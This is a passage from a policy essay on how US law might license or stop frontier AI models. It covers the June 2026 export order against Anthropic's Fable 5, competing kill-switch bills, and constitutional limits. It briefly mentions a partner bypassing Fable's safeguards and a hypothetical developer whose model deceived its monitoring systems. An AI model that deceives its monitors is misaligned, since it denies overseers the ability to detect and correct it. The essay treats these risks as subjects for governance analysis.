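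None of these measures would stop officials from quietly preferring companies they know. Britain's main bank regulator has a legal duty to facilitate competition, though its duty to keep banks sound comes first. An AI regulator with a similar duty could publish waiting times and refusal rates by company size, which would reveal some kinds of favouritism. A theoretical model in Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* predicts that when companies test a product only briefly before applying, wrongful refusals will be concentrated among smaller companies and wrongful approvals among larger ones. It predicts the reverse when testing is long. AI developers often have only weeks for final tests, so the first prediction seems closer to their situation, but nobody has yet tested it on them.

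### Approval or a yearly audit

For a start-up, getting its first model approved is probably a greater burden than annual audits, even though audits recur and approval may happen only once. Suppose a safety case costs $5 million, and a two-month review postpones sales of $30 million a month. If those sales were lost, approval would cost the start-up $65 million, as much as six and a half years of audits at $10 million a year. The cost would be lower if customers waited for the model, and higher if a rival's model reached them first.

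An audit law can also let a company grow before the costs begin. By the time a start-up is large enough to need an audit in Illinois, it has the revenue to pay for one. An approval law can't exempt small companies in this way, because a start-up's first model might be as dangerous as anything Larch has built.

Established companies would apply for approval more often, since they release more models. A company with 13 launches a year, as Anthropic had in 2026, might prepare a dozen safety cases while a start-up prepared one. That would make the total cost less unequal, but the established company would get better at applying each time and would have other models on sale throughout the process. Rogers's results suggest that this experience is very valuable.

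Audits could still be worse for newcomers. If legislators set the threshold at $20 million in revenue, a $10 million audit would take half the revenue of a company at the threshold, whereas a quick review against published tests might cost much less. Auditors might also assign their best staff to their largest clients. But legislators can raise the threshold, and more auditors can be trained. The wait for approval is harder to remove, because the regulator needs the time to find out whether the model is dangerous.

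## Who should be able to stop a model

A regulator that reviews a model also needs the legal power to stop it. No American statute grants that power specifically over frontier models, but in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of another.

### A voluntary review and a compulsory ban

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models to cover, according to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order explicitly imposed no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it gave companies no rights they could enforce in court. It also did not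 define "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials had until 1 August to define it.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The law firm HSF Kramer reports the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

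*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the technique could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

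Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. It also reported that when Anthropic tried this on at least eight other models, including much weaker ones, all produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government had published neither its order nor its evidence when it acted, so outsiders could not compare the two accounts.

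On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Lutnick said that officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

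On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Two White House offices had asked OpenAI to stagger the release so that the government could test the model's security first, according to Quartz (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had agreed because this seemed the quickest route to a general release, but that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

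In early August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework promised in June. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret.

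Since then the administration has relied on self-policing. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed September's voluntary accord. They agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A federal task force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The task force's report is due around the start of February.

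### A licence in all but name

Critics say the administration created a licensing system without asking Congress. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials decided what standard a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the secrecy and the lack of legal limits on what officials can ask for.

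There is some reason to suspect favouritism. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, after the company tried to restrict military uses of its models. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the export order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking ability. But it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which suggests officials were worried about more than one company. Officials could have had both a real security concern and a grudge. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell how much each mattered.

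Six days after the order, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions. The letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), is a good guide to what a fair licensing law would need.

They asked whether the department had judged all models by the same standard. On 12 June officials had not published a standard, since they hadn't yet completed the NSA's classified tests. If officials published a list of the dangers they look for and the result that would stop a release, a developer could run similar tests months before launch.

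The members also wanted to know whether Anthropic had received the facts behind the order and a chance to fix the problem. Sacks says the administration asked for a fix. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific reasons and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. When the evidence is classified, the law could let company staff with security clearances read it and could require a public summary.

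The export order also had no end date, so Anthropic did not know whether its models would be offline for a week or a year. A fixed deadline for deciding whether to restore access would help, but how much depends on what happens when officials miss it. Under the American AI Security Act, for example, the developer could then go ahead.

Appeals are harder to arrange. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so companies lack the usual rights to notice, correction and court review. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond the statute, but a lawsuit can easily take longer than a model stays competitive. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued, but the government lifted the controls a week later. An appeal is useful to an AI developer only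 if a court has to decide it within days or weeks.

The members also asked who would decide whether to restore access. If political appointees decide, a company has reason to court them. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the other party. A statute could forbid officials to consider a company's politics or the political views expressed in its models' output, and require them to record every contact with the White House about a pending decision. An inspector or a judge could then check whether officials had followed these rules, though the rules wouldn't prevent favouritism.

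### What existing law allows

LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that the government could not license frontier AI under existing laws, though several would allow parts of a licensing scheme. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress periodically renews, to make developers report their safety test results, until President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. In theory, a president might also use the Act to direct scarce chips away from companies that failed to meet safety conditions. LawAI thinks this is unlikely, and no president has used the Act's power to allocate goods since the end of the Cold War.

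Export controls allowed faster action in June, but they fit the problem badly. The Commerce Department can send a single company a letter requiring a licence for a particular export, and has often done so for chips going to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it covered foreigners of every nationality anywhere in the world.

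The legal dispute is mainly over whether using a model counts as exporting it. Sending the trained parameters abroad almost certainly would, but Fable's customers received only the model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department has also said that potential access to a technology isn't the same as releasing it. It could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay argues that this is unconvincing, because the rules don't treat releasing ordinary compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal basis,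 but he also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law were clear.

Even if the order was lawful, export law controls who may use a model, not whether the model is safe. Anthropic had to cut off Americans only because it couldn't identify them, and it has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' nationality. If it received the same order next year, it might be able to keep serving American customers, including criminals. Export rules also generally exempt software that is freely available to download, so they probably wouldn't cover many open-weight models, which are the hardest to withdraw.

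Courts might also be reluctant to let an agency read an old statute this broadly. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. A licensing scheme based on a new statute would be much safer from legal challenge.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

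Even if Congress passed such a statute, it could be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to rules that make people get permission before they speak. A licence raises few problems of this kind if releasing a model is like selling a medicine, but most licensing schemes would probably be unconstitutional if it is like publishing a book.

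The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to post encryption software online because foreigners could download it. Two federal appeals courts concluded that source code was protected speech, since programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. One later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before either case settled whether the licence was lawful. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It agreed that code was speech, but held that the government could restrict the program because of what it did when run.

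A frontier model's parameters seem closer to the DVD program. They are billions of numbers that nobody can read for their meaning, and a licensing authority would worry about what they could do, such as break into a power company's network. Developers could argue that they choose how a model answers, much as an editor chooses what to print. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2024 for social media companies that decide which posts to show. The answers might also be speech, or at least something users have a right to receive. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a case about a teenager's death, said she wasn't prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

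The kind of licence would also matter. A licence to run a large data centre would be the easiest to defend because it regulates equipment and electricity, while a licence to publish an open-weight model would be the hardest because publication lets other researchers study and discuss the model. A test for hacking ability would probably survive if officials applied it narrowly, but refusing a licence because a model criticised the president almost certainly would not. Courts could still strike down a scheme that officials called voluntary, because the Supreme Court has held that officials can't use threats to make private companies suppress speech.

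If courts did treat release as speech, a 1965 Supreme Court ruling on film censorship suggests how a licence might survive. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. The Court struck down the procedure because the cinema had to go to court to overturn a refusal, with no assurance of a quick decision. A lawful scheme had to make the censor go to court and prove its case, and any ban before a court ruled had to be brief. A licence that puts the burden of proof on the developer, as drug approval does, would fail that test.

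Developers could also claim a right to due process, which generally means notice and a hearing before the government takes away something valuable. Courts make an exception for emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize allegedly rotten food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. A regulator could probably stop a dangerous model on the same basis if the developer got a hearing soon after.

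### A judge or the Homeland Security Department

Two of the proposals in Congress would give the government a clear power to stop a model without requiring a licence for every release. Anthropic wrote one of them, a draft bill that would regulate Anthropic itself and its main competitors, and has shown it to legislators.

Under the draft, the government could stop the release or use of a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 people being killed or seriously hurt, or of damage above $1 billion, which is the scale of harm that the state laws call catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and only a federal judge in Washington could order one, according to Reuters. Evaluators registered with the department would periodically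 review each developer and its models. If they concluded that there was such an imminent risk, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, so much of the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment tried to remove would remain.

According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework underlying the bill, which Anthropic published in June, covers developers of very large models if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

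Anthropic says the government should be able to block dangerous models through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Shortly before the export order arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Requiring a judge's approval would provide some protection, because federal judges serve for life. Heads of agencies are less secure, since the Supreme Court has limited Congress's ability to protect them from dismissal by the president since 2020.

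According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, reporters have pointed out that the thresholds are high and that Anthropic would be bound by its own draft. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents developers have disclosed so far caused enough harm to meet the thresholds. That doesn't prove the thresholds are too high, because the draft covers risk and a judge could act before anyone was hurt. But the 50-casualty and $1 billion figures come from laws that decide what companies must plan for and report. Using them to decide when the government can intervene is much more favourable to developers. The draft would also override some state AI laws, and many Democrats oppose doing so.

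The second proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Companies would report certain incidents to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

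A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for other breaches. Larch, the hypothetical developer with $2 billion in annual revenue, takes in about $5.5 million a day, so it could not afford to disobey for long. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day and might pay the penalty for a week while it contested the order.

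| | Export order of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Homeland Security Department, after consulting others | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What justifies a stop | A national security concern | A covered incident | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries |
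| What it can stop | Access by foreign nationals | Systems already offered to others | A model's release or use |
| Status in early December | Lifted on 30 June | In a House committee | Private draft |

Neither bill would deal well with Larch's discovery in November that its model had been deceiving the company's monitoring systems. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that the deception created an imminent risk of a disaster, with only a worrying sign as evidence. The Kill Switch Act applies only if the company offering a system earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Larch released its model in July, so on a literal reading the Act wouldn't cover the model yet. Developers now replace models within weeks or months, so the newest and most capable ones could routinely fall outside the Act unless the rules counted successive versions as one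 system.

The Act would probably also not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. It excludes structured testing, during which the break-in began, and systems a company hasn't offered to others, such as OpenAI's prototype. Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends in early January, but it hasn't left committee. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that in September Kennedy was preparing his own kill-switch bill and senators expected none of the pending AI bills to move soon.

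A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further than either. According to Crowell & Moring, it would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Developers would therefore have to stop without any official having to prove a danger.

### Refusing at will or proving imminent catastrophe

A regulator that can refuse without giving reasons can act on a suspicion, which is valuable when tests are poor and some harms are irreversible. But it can use the same power to get other things it wants. In June, while officials were deciding whether to lift the controls, Anthropic promised the government computing power, staff and earlier access to its models. Those promises may well improve safety, but another administration could demand that a chatbot stop criticising the president, and a company losing millions of dollars a day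 might agree without telling anyone.

A regulator that must first prove imminent catastrophe has much less room to abuse its power, but it may almost never act. US health secretaries have had a similar emergency power since 1962, which lets them suspend a drug at once if it poses an "imminent hazard", but they have used it only once, in 1977, for the diabetes drug phenformin. Drug companies usually withdraw a dangerous product when the FDA asks, partly because the agency has other powers over them. A frontier developer under Anthropic's draft would have less reason to agree to such a request, because it would know how hard the government's case was to prove.

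The standard of proof could greatly affect when the government can pause a model. Suppose a month's pause would cost $500 million and prevent any disaster, and a disaster would cost $100 billion. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%, since 0.5% of $100 billion is $500 million. If the government had to convince a judge that a disaster was more likely than not, it would need to show a chance above 50%, a hundred times higher. Published accounts of Anthropic's draft don't specify how likely the harm must be, and the word "imminent" could rule out a slow danger however likely it was. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has the same weakness because it also depends on an imminent catastrophic risk.

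A law could avoid both extremes by requiring more proof the longer a stop lasts. Officials could stop a model for 14 days if they gave the developer written reasons and had reasonable grounds to suspect a serious danger. After that they would need a judge's approval, and the judge would require stronger evidence for each extension. Federal courts already apply a similar limit in civil cases, where an emergency order made without hearing the other side normally lasts no more than 14 days. The Center for American Progress also favours a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

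Under such a rule, the government would have had to bring Amazon's report to a judge by 26 June, and Anthropic could have presented its tests of the other models. Fable might not have returned any sooner, but the judge would have had to explain the decision, so OpenAI and everyone else could have learned what kind of flaw justifies withdrawing a model.

The law could require less evidence to delay a new model than to withdraw one that hospitals and businesses already depend on. Open-weight models need the most caution before release, because no order can recall them afterwards. They also have the strongest claim to protection as speech, so a government that wanted to hold one back would need to act quickly and be ready to defend its reasons in court.
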